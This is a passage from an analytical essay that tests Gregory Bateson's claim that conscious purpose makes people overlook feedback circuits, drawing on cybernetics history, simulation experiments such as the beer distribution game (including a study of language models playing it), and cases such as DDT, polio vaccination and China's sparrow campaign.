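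### Purpose as a circuit

The founders of cybernetics had reason to object to Bateson's picture of purpose, because they had defined purpose in terms of feedback. *The Birth of Cybernetics*, a historical account, traces the idea to Wiener's war work with Bigelow, when they were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state and an intended one.

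Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, turned this into a set of definitions. They defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, and called it purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They argued that only some machines have purposes in this sense. A target-seeking torpedo has one, but a clock, though it serves its owner's purpose, does not move towards any final state.

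They then divided purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal guide it while it is under way. A person carrying a glass of water to his mouth chooses the goal, not the muscle movements, and continual small corrections bring the glass there. Damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, can upset these corrections, so that the patient's hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. By contrast, a snake's strike at a frog is probably too fast for any signal from the frog to alter it once it has begun.

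Rosenblueth and his colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. They were less consistent about purpose in general. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require" such feedback, but they also counted a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, though the snake may get no signal from the frog once the strike has begun. Presumably they meant that the snake needs a signal from the frog at some time, if only to aim. Either way, they treated the return path as part of what makes an action purposeful, whereas Bateson complained that purpose leaves it out.

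Bateson knew the paper well. Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact* describes a later interview with him and Mead in *CoEvolution Quarterly*, in which he apparently gave the paper's authors, title, journal and year from memory. Mead called it "the first great paper on cybernetics".

William Powers, an engineer who worked outside the universities, took the idea much further. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) blamed four blunders for delaying the revolution in psychology that cybernetics had seemed likely to bring. One was a failure to describe control from the point of view of the controlling system. He explained that point of view to general readers in "On Purpose", a 1986 essay in the American Society of Cybernetics' *Continuing the Conversation*, a newsletter that had started as a forum on Bateson's ideas.

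Powers began by asking how animals and people bring about the same outcomes again and again with movements that vary almost at random. A driver keeping her car in its lane on a gusty day never steers in quite the same way twice, because the wind pushes the car differently each time and she has to compensate by the right amount. Powers argued that an organism does this by comparing what it perceives with an inner standard for what it ought to perceive, and acting to reduce the difference. The steering and the car's position each depend on the other, so a lineal description is wrong. Yin later restated this conclusion in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, arguing that linear causation does not apply to any control system with negative feedback.

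If this is right, purposive action is already circular. Bateson's own parable supports this. When Adam climbs on the first box, he finds that he still cannot reach the apple, so he gets another box. This is negative feedback, with the distance between his hand and the apple as the error.

Bateson thought that action is circular whether or not the person acting knows it. In the London lecture, he took the case of Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, who thought he could control public opinion in Germany. Such a man must have spies to tell him what people are saying about his propaganda, and must then respond to what they say. "Therefore he cannot have a simple lineal control," Bateson concluded. He objected to the plan in the person's head, in which the controller acts on others from outside.

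The two views are compatible because they concern different circuits. Adam's circuit runs from his hand to the apple and back, and it works well. The circuit that matters for the topsoil runs from his success to the state of the garden and back to how easily he can feed himself. He can use the first without suspecting that the second exists. Similarly, the torpedo corrects for every turn its target makes, but nothing in its circuit responds to the consequences of the sinking.

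Powers's theory sharpens Bateson's point, because in that theory an organism controls only what it perceives. The farmer perceives insects. If the birds' decline brings the insects back, he will find out that something is wrong, so pursuing his purpose does give him feedback on any circuit that returns to what he is watching. But the feedback comes late, and he cannot tell from the number of insects why they are back. He may conclude that he used too little spray, or that they came from a careless neighbour's field. If a circuit returns to something he is not watching, such as the soil, his mistake may not be corrected at all.

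### An argument in a newsletter

Bateson never answered Powers. Laurence Richards, then president of the American Society of Cybernetics, reported that Bateson apparently hadn't known of Powers's work, except perhaps through a doctoral student who was reading it. Others took up the argument after Bateson's death.

Michael Yocum, a psychotherapist who admired Powers's book, complained in 1987 that Powers now seemed to be writing about only half of the circuit. Powers said that behaviour controls perception, but did not add that perception also controls behaviour. Yocum thought the smallest unit that can act or decide was a whole circuit in which organism and environment are equally necessary, and he wrote that "half a loop is lethal". He also preferred "influence" to "control", because "control" suggests someone manipulating from outside.

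Philip Runkel, who taught education at the University of Oregon, answered that Powers's diagrams show both halves, with a line between the organism and its environment and a loop that crosses it. Mary Powers, answering for herself and her husband, defended the asymmetry, quoting one of his drafts, which said that "the inanimate world contains no natural control systems". A person whose perception is disturbed acts to restore it, but the world does not rearrange a person's perceptions to restore disturbed behaviour.

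That answer works for the driver, because the wind does not depend on where the car is, but it works poorly for Bateson's cases, in which the environment is mostly alive. Birds, bootleggers and the other members of a family all act to keep things as they want them, and they resist when somebody disturbs those things.

In the 1968 paper, Bateson illustrated this with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the mallet is a flamingo and the ball is a hedgehog. Alice has a purpose and steers towards it competently enough, but the flamingo has purposes too, and neither understands the other's. Her trouble is that she doesn't know what the flamingo is trying to do, even though she gets feedback, such as seeing that it has twisted round to look at her.

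This narrows the fourth premise. The missing part of the circuit is most likely to spoil a plan when it runs through people or other creatures that control things for themselves. Stones and wind do not work to hold anything constant against a planner, though they can still surprise him, and some purely physical circuits are powerful.

### Is consciousness at fault?

Bateson's title refers to conscious purpose, but the argument so far has hardly depended on consciousness. The torpedo has an extremely narrow view and no consciousness. Rosenblueth and colleagues cited the amoeba as a creature that merely follows whatever source it is reacting to. Powers held that any control system has purpose, even the enzymes that repair DNA, and listed consciousness among the irrelevant issues that control theory removes.

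Selection by a goal, then, seems to be what cuts the circuit. Any system, conscious or not, that takes in only what bears on D will miss D's later effects. Paragraph 14 allows this reading, since Bateson blamed consciousness only insofar as purpose determines its contents. He also did not think that the unconscious parts of the mind see everything. In the London lecture, he said that his slight experience of LSD had left him thinking that pure dream was rather trivial, like pure purpose. In his view, people who merely let unconscious material gush out were exchanging one partial view for another.

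Consciousness may still matter for how fast the damage comes. In paragraph 13 of the 1968 paper, Bateson compared culture with biological evolution. He wrote that biologists presume changes to an animal's body during its life do not alter the genes it passes on, so a species cannot redesign itself to suit a plan. Cultures can, because people notice things around them and change what they do and teach. Bateson saw consciousness as the channel between environment and culture, and thought it incomplete and probably distorting. One person's mistaken idea, drawn from one arc of a circuit, can become the practice of a million farms in a few years, leaving the rest of the system much less time to adjust.

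The kind of goal matters as well. Someone who wants to get D and then turn to something else has little reason to ask what D leads to, but someone who wants to keep a thing going has to ask. A person with diabetes who injects insulin wants her blood sugar to stay within limits all day. If she injects too much, she will feel shaky, eat something sweet, and then find her sugar too high. She soon learns to think about the whole sequence, because otherwise she would fail. Her purpose is as conscious as the farmer's, but it makes her look for at least one circuit.

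So Bateson's phrase "conscious purpose" is too broad a name for the fault, which more likely lies in wanting to reach a result and move on. Wanting to hold something steady helps somewhat, because it draws attention to the circuits that disturb that one thing, though not to the others. The farmer would not be much wiser if he resolved to keep the insects at 200 forever but still counted only insects.

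### Cybernetics has purposes too

Bateson's argument also has to apply to Bateson himself. People developed cybernetics consciously and for purposes of their own, such as shooting down aircraft. If they discovered circuits this way, and Bateson could describe those circuits to an audience in London, then conscious purpose can show whole circuits and not only arcs.

This refutes the strong version of the premise. Anyone who understands the two equations for the field has a conscious picture of a complete circuit, drawn for the practical purpose of having fewer insects. Powers's engineers also built control systems to regulate machines.

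It does much less harm to the careful version, which says that circuits "tend" to escape notice. The history of the engine governor gives that version some support, though only weak support. James Watt fitted governors to steam engines in the 1780s, but the mathematical theory of why some governors settle and others swing out of control began with a paper that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published in 1868. For eighty years, engineers built and used a closed circuit with only a rough idea of how it behaved as a whole. The delay may have come as much from missing mathematics as from any blindness caused by purpose.

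Andrew McLaughlin raised a different doubt in a 1985 article excerpted in the American Society of Cybernetics newsletter. He sympathised with ecological views of nature, but noted that "cybernetic circularity" is as much a metaphor as the linear image of causes. He thought that comparing the two images directly with the facts could not settle which is right. That may be true of the claim that nature as a whole is circular, but in the field the two images lead to different predictions, which can be checked by counting insects. The farmer who thinks in arcs expects fewer, and the ecologist expects more.

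Some people now deliberately use cybernetics to manage nature. In *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance*, Manzoor (2017) mathematically modeled people who consume a shared natural resource to find the conditions under which it lasts. In the model, people overcome free-riding when they give great weight to social information and less to information about the resource. Free-riding means that each person takes more and leaves restraint to others. When people overcome it, both the stock and their consumption do well.

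That finding complicates Bateson's account of wisdom. The consumers in the model do better when they give less weight to the state of the resource, which is the part of the larger system Bateson wanted people to know about. Only the modeller sees the whole circuit. This evidence suggests that a society might behave well without its members knowing why, if the circuits among them happen to be good. But this is only a model, and Manzoor chose what to put in it and defined beforehand what would count as sustainable.

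Every model-builder makes such choices, and this supports Bateson's point, because the purpose of a model determines which links of a circuit go into it. The equations for the field contain two species, while Bateson's oak wood held perhaps a thousand. They leave out insects that become resistant to the spray and the chemical's effects in the soil. Someone who replaces an arc with a small circuit has still cut that circuit out of a larger one. He does gain something, because he no longer expects spraying to leave fewer than 500 insects when the equations give 800. A farmer who learned the two equations would put up nest boxes, but he would still know nothing about the birds' predators.

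## Do people overlook feedback in experiments?

Bateson's fourth premise is that people tend to miss the links through which the results of their actions come back to them, and that purpose makes them do so. Experimenters can test the first claim by putting people in charge of a simulated system and comparing their results with the best possible ones. Testing the second requires comparing people who have a goal with people who don't, which few of the well-known experiments do.

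### Beer, fish and reindeer

Business schools have used the beer distribution game since the 1960s to teach students how supply chains behave. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the order from the player below them and decide how much to order from the player above. Orders and shipments take weeks to arrive, the players may not talk, and only the retailer sees what customers want. Each week, a case in stock costs a player 50 cents, and a case owed but not yet delivered costs a dollar.

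John Sterman of MIT analysed the game in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). His customers ordered four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on. That was the only change, yet orders swung between very low and very high, and the swings were larger closer to the factory. The 44 players whose records he could use had an average cost of about $2,000 a team, compared with about $200 for the best version of a simple ordering rule. Each player put a dollar into a pot for the team with the lowest costs, so they had a small incentive to do well.

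The players' main mistake was to forget beer that was already on its way. A wholesaler who is 10 cases short might order 10 extra, which take four weeks to arrive. If she looks only at her empty shelves, she orders 10 extra in each of the next three weeks too, and 40 cases arrive to fill a gap of 10. Sterman fitted an ordering rule to each player's decisions and found that the average player gave beer on order only about a third of the weight they gave to beer in stock.

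After the game, most players blamed the customers. They supposed that demand had gone up and down, and some refused to believe Sterman when he showed them that it hadn't. Few suggested that their own orders had caused the swings. This resembles Bateson's account of the man in a mess who blames the rest of the system, though the players had a better excuse, because three of the four on each team never saw a customer's order.

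A player may also understand the whole circuit and still do badly because her neighbour panics. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue tested part of this in 2006 by letting some teams see everyone's stocks. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the extra information reduced the swings but did not end them.

In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), the economist Erling Moxnes asked 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, to manage a simulated fish stock. Each had sole rights to the stock, so nobody had to compete for fish. Even so, on average they built 60% more fleet capacity than they needed and drove the stock 15% below its best level.

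Moxnes's *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* describes another experiment, in which people set reindeer quotas for a district where earlier herds had eaten most of the lichen. All of them set the quotas too high. Moxnes blamed "static mental models", in which a pasture feeds a fixed number of animals and the only problem is to find that number.

A fixed herd size can fail because lichen growth depends on how much lichen is already there. Suppose a pasture adds the most lichen, 100 tonnes a year, when lichen covers half of it, but only 75 tonnes when lichen covers a quarter. A herd that eats 80 tonnes a year can live on the pasture indefinitely at half cover. At a quarter, it eats 5 tonnes more than grows, so the next year there is less lichen, and what remains grows more slowly still. The quickest way to build a large herd from there is to cut it sharply, let the lichen recover, and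 then let the herd grow.

Advice did not obviously solve the problem. When Moxnes (2009), in *Are advice adhered to?*, gave people advice on the reindeer task and offered a symbolic prize to the best managers, their answers tended to vary more.

Moxnes's fish and reindeer experiments suggest that people handle feedback worse than Bateson thought. Bateson argued that planners miss feedback because it lies outside what they are watching. Moxnes's managers misjudged it even though it acted through the very thing they were watching.

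### Mayors of an imaginary town

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner had people manage much larger systems. In a 1983 study by Dörner and his colleagues, 48 participants each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a town of about 3,700 people with a municipal watch factory. They could change almost anything, from taxes to housing, and a computer calculated the effects using some two thousand linked variables. In an earlier simulation, of an African region that he called Tanaland, participants typically improved medical care and the food supply, but the population then outgrew the food and there was famine.

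Dörner reported that the mayors who did well asked more often why things happened and checked what their decisions had done. The poor ones tended to jump from one problem to the next or bury themselves in a single problem they could handle. He called many of their decisions "ballistic" because, like someone who fires a cannonball without looking where it lands, they never checked the results.

Dörner's Lohhausen experiment is the closest laboratory parallel to the planners Bateson described, but it is weak evidence. Nobody knows the best way to run the simulated town, so Dörner had to judge success by a mixture of indicators. The good mayors may have asked better questions because their towns were going well and left them time to think.

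His finding that intelligence test scores barely predicted who would govern well did not hold up. In 2015, Matthias Stadler and colleagues pooled later studies of complex simulated problems and found a substantial correlation, about 0.43, between intelligence and performance. Weaker reasoning ability may therefore partly explain why the bad mayors did badly.

### Mistakes that need no goal

All these managers had a goal, so we can't tell from their failures whether having a goal made them fail. Other experimenters have asked people only to predict what a system will do.

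Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) showed graduate students at an elite university how fast water ran into and out of a bathtub, and asked them to sketch the water level. Fewer than half got it right. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students, most of them at MIT, a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute. Almost all of them could read the graph, since 96% found the minute when the most people entered. But only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest.

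The answer needs no calculation. The store fills up as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the two lines cross. Nearly 30% of the students instead chose the minute when the lines were furthest apart, which is when the store was filling fastest.

Cronin and colleagues then tried changes meant to eliminate the errors. The table gives the share of people who answered correctly with and without each change.

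| Change | Participants, with and without | Store fullest, with and without | Store emptiest, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars in place of lines | 64 and 63 | 69% and 52% | 55% and 41% |
| Sentences in place of lines | 59 and 63 | 47% and 52% | 42% and 41% |
| A bathtub in place of the store | 13 and 18 | 23% and 22% | 31% and 17% |
| Early release for correct answers, first try | 32 and 37 | 16% and 19% | 13% and 22% |
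| A very easy warm-up problem | 37 and 37 | 27% and 8% | 38% and 16% |

They concluded that the display, the setting and the incentive were not to blame, and that people lack a basic grasp of accumulation. That is a little stronger than the results in the table support. The bars and the warm-up may well have helped, and the bathtub group, with only thirteen people, was too small to reveal anything but a very large effect. Still, no change brought scores close to 100%. People who learned that their answers were wrong often could not correct them. After six tries, about a fifth of the group with early release had still not found the answer, and further tries did not help.

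When Cronin and colleagues asked 282 students to draw the number of people in the store, 71% of the wrong drawings had the same shape as the flow. People seem to assume that a total follows the same pattern as the flow into it. The national debt keeps rising until the government runs a surplus, but someone who makes this assumption would expect it to fall whenever the deficit falls.

Wording may matter more than these results suggest. According to *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, most participants solved such problems when the experimenters put them in words. Cronin's version in sentences did not help, but it listed twelve minutes of arrivals and departures, as a table would. Sterman reported in 2010 that students did better after an introductory course on such systems, so teaching can at least partly correct the weakness.

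A store that fills and empties has no feedback in it. People who cannot keep track of that one total are unlikely to manage a circuit that contains several, such as the amount of beer on its way to the wholesaler. This difficulty explains many of the failures of Sterman's and Moxnes's managers without appealing to conscious purpose.

Peter White, a psychologist at Cardiff, studied something closer to Bateson's oak wood. From the late 1990s he described food webs to people and asked what would happen to each species if the numbers of one of them changed. They judged that the effect would weaken as it spread from species to species, which White called the dissipation effect. Bateson would have said that they were treating the web like a kicked stone, because they seemed to imagine that the influence of the first change gradually runs out, as the energy of a kick does.

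That is often a sensible guess, but in a closed circuit it can be quite wrong. In the farmer's field, the spray that killed only insects had a lasting effect only on the birds. White's participants had no reason to prefer one answer to another, so people can think in arcs without having a purpose.

### What a target does to learning

In *The Impact of Goal Specificity on Strategy Use and the Acquisition of Problem Structure* (1996), Regina Vollmeyer, Bruce Burns and Keith Holyoak tested whether purpose makes things worse by giving some people a goal, leaving others without it, and comparing what they learned about the same system.

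Their participants worked with a simulated tank of sea animals. They could change four conditions, such as the salt and the temperature, and watch how the numbers of four species changed. All of them had time to find out how the tank worked. Half knew from the beginning the exact numbers they would later have to reach. The others knew only that they should explore, and received the same target afterwards.

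The two groups reached the target about equally well, but the people who had known it from the start drew less accurate diagrams of what affected what and did worse when the experimenters set a new target. Bateson's argument requires this combination of success with the goal and a poorer grasp of the system around it.

The difference lay partly in how they experimented. People with a target tended to change several things at once to get closer to it, while the explorers more often changed one thing at a time. Suppose that each unit of salt adds 3 lobsters and each degree of warmth removes 2. Someone who adds 10 units of salt and 10 degrees sees 10 more lobsters, but could just as well conclude that salt adds 1 and warmth does nothing. If she wanted more lobsters, she has no reason to be dissatisfied. Someone who adds only the salt sees 30 more lobsters and can tell that each unit adds 3.

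Vollmeyer's tank doesn't quite test Bateson's claim, because it has hardly any feedback circuits. The salt affects the lobsters, but the lobsters don't affect the salt. The one exception is a species whose numbers shrink by a fixed share each round, so its current size affects its later size. The experiment therefore shows that people with a target overlook links, but not that they overlook return links more than other links.

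In 1984 Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent simulated a sugar factory with a feedback circuit. The manager chooses the number of workers each week. The output, in thousands of tons, is twice the number of workers, in hundreds, minus last week's output, give or take a random thousand tons. Leaving out the random part, if last week's output was 3 and she employs 600 people, the factory makes 2 × 6 − 3 = 9. If she keeps all 600, it makes 12 − 9 = 3 the next week, then 9 again, then 3. To hold output at 9 she needs 900 workers. The rule "600 workers make 9,000 tons" describes only an arc of the circuit, so it fails the following week.

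Berry and Broadbent found that people got better at running the factory with practice without getting better at answering questions about it. In 1997, Bruce Geddes and Rosemary Stevenson used a similar hidden rule for a computer character called Clegg, whose friendliness depended on his own previous mood as well as on what the participant said to him. People who looked for the pattern in his behaviour learned more about it than people who had to keep him at one level of friendliness. The second group missed a feedback link, the effect of Clegg's last mood on his next one. The circuit is small and artificial, but this experiment comes closer to Bateson's premise than any of the others.

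Several people have repeated the basic finding, including Burns and Vollmeyer in 2002 and Magda Osman, who replicated and extended their work in *Observation Can Be as Effective as Action in Problem Solving* (2008). Some of her participants learned by watching instead of acting, and a specific goal harmed them in the same way. People who only watch cannot spoil their evidence by changing several things at once. If the watchers with a goal saw trials as informative as the others did, the goal must have affected what they learned from the trials, as Bateson thought purpose does.

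### Why a target gets in the way

The effect has other explanations. *Goal Specificity and Learning*, a review of the literature, compares three of them.

- John Sweller, an Australian psychologist, proposed that chasing a target uses up memory. The learner has to keep the present state, the wanted state and the difference between them in mind, which leaves less room for noticing rules.
- Vollmeyer and her colleagues held that people search either for rules or for actions that bring them nearer to a result, and that a target draws them towards the actions.
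- Craig Miller, Jill Lehman and Kenneth Koedinger argued that what matters is whether the goal suits the thing to be learned.

Bateson's account is closest to the one Vollmeyer gave. Sweller's also resembles it, because a target fills a small memory much as purpose fills a small consciousness. But Bateson's and Sweller's accounts predict different things about remedies. If memory is the problem, a target should do no harm to someone who can write everything down. If purpose directs the search, she will fill her notebook with facts about the target.

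Miller and his colleagues used a computer game in which students steered a puck into a net by placing electric charges. Students who only had to score learned less than those who played freely. But students who had to send the puck along a particular path learned about as much as the free players, although their goal was the most specific. To follow the path, they had to understand how the charges moved the puck. Like the case of the woman with diabetes, this counts against any claim that goals in themselves keep people from seeing how a system works.

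Discouragement may matter too. Vollmeyer, Rheinberg and Burns used the same tank, presented as a chemistry laboratory, and measured people's motivation while they worked. They reasoned that people given a specific target in a difficult task repeatedly see that they have failed, become discouraged, and may then choose worse strategies. If repeated failure is the cause, a target that people could reach easily should do less harm.

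People who never work out how a system works may do better with a specific goal than by exploring. Pretz and Zimmerman's *When the goal gets in the way* reports three experiments in which people predicted which way a balance would tip, given weights at various distances from the middle. Having no specific goal led some participants to discover the rule. Among those who never discovered it, however, people with a specific goal were faster and more accurate on the difficult problems.

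On the whole, the evidence favours a modest version of the fourth premise. Wanting a particular result usually makes people learn less about a system, at least over the minutes or hours that an experiment lasts. But people handle feedback badly even before they are given a goal, and a weak grasp of accumulation probably explains more of their poor performance in the beer game than purpose does. Bateson was right that planners see only parts of feedback circuits, but he seems to have blamed purpose too much for this.

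### Language models play the beer game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players of the beer game with language models and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Without any special help, teams of Alibaba's small model Qwen-3 4B spent 77% less than the students, and teams of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini spent 33% less. Earlier models spent roughly twice as much as the students.

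Students are easy to beat at this game. If these students did as badly as Sterman's players, whose costs were about ten times the benchmark, Qwen-3 4B's costs would still be more than twice the benchmark after a 77% saving. This is only a rough estimate, because the two games differed in length and perhaps in other ways.

The models were also erratic. Over 30 runs with the same customers and instructions, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927 and its worst was 8,644. Qwen-3 4B's orders varied little between runs at the retailer but a great deal at the factory, and the variation grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues let the model answer each question 10 or even 100 times and used the most common answer, but the orders remained unstable. They attributed this to the models' lack of a stable way to manage stock, not to chance. The models made systematic errors, such as overreacting to unfilled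 orders or neglecting beer on its way, as Sterman's players did in 1989.

Long and colleagues told four models what customers were ordering that week, which cut costs for all four by 7% to 38%. Telling the models about stocks or beer on order helped little and often made the swings worse. Human teams had gained from seeing stocks, so a remedy that works for people may not work for models. The largest gains in reliability came from further training with a reward based on the whole supply chain's costs.

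The models in these results were not the strongest of their time, and a stronger one might do much better. Some models already know the theory. *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams* reports that ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 scored above the class average on both the midterm and the final in a graduate course on feedback systems, while DeepSeek scored closer to the average. These scores don't show whether such a model would account for beer that had been ordered but not yet delivered. When Berry and Broadbent explained the sugar factory to people, those people got better at answering questions about it but did not run it any better.

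## Have purposeful interventions failed in the way he described?

The beer game is played with imaginary money, but Bateson was worried about real interventions. The two he discussed most were DDT and the polio vaccine. He described both in a few sentences with hardly any figures, but both have a long record that he did not live to see.

### What DDT did

The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects and won a Nobel Prize for it in 1948. In his 1967 paper on art, Bateson reasoned that spraying might kill so many insects that the birds that eat them would starve. Farmers would then need more DDT to kill the insects the birds no longer ate. He thought it more likely that the birds would die sooner, from eating poisoned insects. In his 1970 testimony to the Hawaii senators, he added that insects were becoming immune, that industry was heavily committed to making DDT,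 and that the world had become addicted to it.

There is good evidence that spraying can bring pests back, as it did in the model of the farmer's field. In the 1880s an Australian scale insect was ruining California's citrus groves. The entomologist Albert Koebele then sent over the vedalia beetle, which eats it. The beetle kept the scale rare for more than fifty years, until growers in the mid-1940s sprayed DDT against other pests. The spray killed the beetles, and the scale returned. At about the same time, Paul DeBach of the University of California deliberately produced a mealybug outbreak. He sprayed some trees with a little DDT, which killed the mealybug's enemies but did it little harm. Mealybugs became much more numerous on those trees than on unsprayed ones.

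Bateson described the right kind of circuit, but in both cases the pest's enemies were other insects rather than birds, so a farmer who watched only the birds would have had no warning.

Rice growers in Indonesia had similar trouble with later insecticides, which killed the spiders and insects that eat the brown planthopper. In 1986 the government banned 57 insecticides from rice fields, and it soon cut subsidies on others. Insecticide use fell by more than half over the following years while the rice harvest kept growing. Farmers also planted resistant varieties and learned to count pests before spraying, so the ban wasn't the only reason for these results, but the harvests show that much of the spraying had been useless or harmful.

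Bateson was right about immunity, since houseflies in Sweden and Italy were surviving DDT by 1947. He was less accurate about addiction, because farmers depended on spraying but not on DDT itself. American use of DDT peaked at about 80 million pounds in 1959 and had fallen to about 12 million by the early 1970s, before the government banned most uses in 1972. Many farmers had switched to other insecticides, partly because DDT no longer worked.

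The worst damage to birds came by a route Bateson did not describe. DDT breaks down slowly and builds up in fat, so an animal that eats many contaminated animals accumulates a large dose. One of DDT's breakdown products thins the eggshells of birds of prey, and the parents crush the eggs. Using old egg collections, the British naturalist Derek Ratcliffe reported in 1967 that peregrine eggshells had become lighter from about 1947, soon after DDT came into general use. By the mid-1960s no peregrines were breeding in the eastern United States.

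DDT did this damage, but it also saved people from malaria. Sri Lanka had nearly three million cases a year in the mid-1940s and only 17 in 1963, after a campaign of spraying inside houses. The government then stopped spraying, and by 1969 there were more than half a million cases a year. This is a better example of dependence than any that Bateson gave. People who live for years without malaria lose their partial immunity, so the country is more vulnerable than before if spraying stops too soon. But Sri Lanka eventually eliminated malaria with other insecticides, drugs and careful tracking of cases, and the World Health Organization certified it free of the disease in 2016.

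Bateson took account of the lives DDT saved, but he listed the resulting population growth among its harms, alongside the poisoned animals. A reader who thinks that saving a child from malaria is good in itself will judge DDT differently on the same facts.

### Polio after the vaccine

In 1967 Bateson said that research on polio had ceased, or was at best confined to improving the vaccines. That was wrong, even as a forecast. In 1981 two teams published the virus's complete genetic sequence, in 1985 another worked out the structure of the particle, and in 1989 researchers identified the molecule on human cells that the virus attaches to. Much of this work had little to do with curing polio; virologists had found the virus easy to grow and wanted to know how viruses work. Funders with practical aims did move their money elsewhere, as Bateson said, but other people's curiosity kept the research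 going.

The later history of the vaccine supports his general argument better than his own version did. Albert Sabin's oral vaccine, which most poor countries used, contains a live, weakened virus. It multiplies in a child's gut, passes out in the stools and reaches other children, immunising some whom the vaccinators missed. But where few children are immune, the weakened virus can keep spreading for a year or more, changing as it does, and may regain the ability to paralyse. Researchers first recognised such an outbreak in Haiti and the Dominican Republic in 2000.

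The planners of the eradication campaign knew about this circuit and tried to break it. The virus has three types, and the natural form of type 2 had disappeared by 1999. So in April 2016, within about two weeks, more than 150 countries removed type 2 from their routine oral vaccine. But some type 2 vaccine virus was still circulating, and children born afterwards lacked gut immunity to it. Health workers fought the outbreaks with a vaccine containing live type 2 virus, which started some new outbreaks. In 2024 a draft review commissioned by the campaign called the change an "unqualified failure" and found that more than 3,000 children had been paralysed.

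The planners saw and modelled a whole circuit but misjudged its strength. In 1967 Bateson defined wisdom as an awareness of circuits, but that awareness was not enough for the planners to get the answer right.

Even so, polio vaccination has done far more good than harm. There were about 350,000 cases in 1988, when the campaign began, and 99 from the natural virus in 2024, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The virus was still spreading in both countries in 2025. WHO estimates that the campaign has spared some 20 million people from paralysis.

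### Bateson's forecasts

Bateson made several predictions in 1969 and 1970 that are definite enough to check.

| Bateson's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| There is perhaps an even chance of getting through twenty years with nothing worse than the destruction of a nation or group of nations (1969) | Nothing worse happened, and nobody used nuclear weapons |
| World famine is possible in the immediate future (1969) | Famines killed very large numbers in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia, but there was no world famine |
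| Fish-eating birds, land birds of prey and the birds that used to eat insect pests are doomed (1970) | Ospreys, bald eagles and peregrines recovered, and insect-eating birds did not die out |
| Carnivorous fish will probably soon contain too much DDT to eat (1970) | This was true in a few places, such as Lake Michigan, but not generally |
| Earthworms may vanish from sprayed areas (1970) | Earthworms took in DDT and poisoned robins that ate them, but did not vanish |

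Bateson's most confident forecast, about the birds, was wrong. Bald eagles in the lower 48 American states went from about 400 nesting pairs in 1963 to nearly 10,000 in 2007. The ban on DDT helped, as did protecting nests and, for peregrines, releasing birds bred in captivity. The ban doesn't excuse the forecast, because Bateson wrote that governments were already beginning to control DDT and still called the birds doomed.

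Bateson's forecast of an even chance is much harder to judge. Suppose an optimist had put the chance of getting through the twenty years at 95%. Getting through was 1.9 times as likely on the optimist's view as on Bateson's, so someone who first found the two equally credible should now favour the optimist by about two to one. That is weak evidence, and a single twenty-year period can't provide stronger evidence.

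His mistake about population is the most interesting because it was a mistake about circuits. He gave the senators a diagram in which population, technology and mistaken ideas about the environment each reinforced itself and the other two. He expected nature to check the growth through famine, war, smog and poisoning. But world population growth had already peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2% a year. Since then the average number of births per woman has fallen from about five to a little over two, and growth has dropped below 1%.

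Population growth has slowed partly because more children survive, girls stay longer at school and couples have contraception, so some of the technology that Bateson blamed for the growth also helped to slow it. He looked for regenerative circuits and harmful limits, and missed a fairly harmless limit of the kind he recommended in his own papers.

His admirers have judged him by his general argument instead. Guddemi, in *Conscious Purpose in 2010*, called the 1968 warning prescient and noted that Bateson was already considering climate change caused by industry. In 1969 Bateson listed the melting of the Antarctic ice cap among the dangers, and Antarctica has been losing ice for decades. Guddemi also compared Bateson's view of nature with several described by the ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues. In one, nature is forgiving and returns to balance. In another, it has several stable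 states. In a third, there is only a small zone of safety, beyond which changes set off further changes.

Guddemi thought that Bateson combined all three views. But in the 1970 testimony, Bateson wrote almost entirely as if the third were true, and the birds recovered, as one would expect from the more forgiving views.

### China's sparrows

The most destructive example of the circuit in the farmer's field happened before Bateson gave any of these talks. In 1958 China began its Four Pests Campaign against flies, mosquitoes, rats and sparrows. Sparrows were included because they ate grain. People smashed their nests and eggs, shot them with slingshots, and beat pots and pans to keep them flying until they dropped from exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years. But sparrows also eat insects, especially in spring and summer, and insects may make up 70 to 80% of their chicks'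 diet.

Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, estimated the damage this did. Nobody had counted sparrows county by county in the 1950s, so they used modern sightings and data on climate, soil and altitude to score how well each county suits sparrows. They then compared harvests before and after the killing, using records that local historians compiled decades later and that are probably more reliable than the official figures of the time.

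Their method compares counties that suit sparrows better than most with the other counties. In the first group, the average rice harvest fell from 55,800 tonnes a year in 1954–57 to 41,520 in 1958–61, a loss of 14,280 tonnes. In the second, it fell from 60,430 to 52,810, a loss of 7,620. China's other problems in those years hit both groups, so the difference of 6,660 tonnes is a rough measure of how much rice a sparrow-friendly county lost each year from losing its sparrows. Their full calculation, which allows for fixed differences between counties and for good and bad years, gives 8,130 tonnes, with a standard error of 3,450 and a plausible range of about 1,400 to 14,900.

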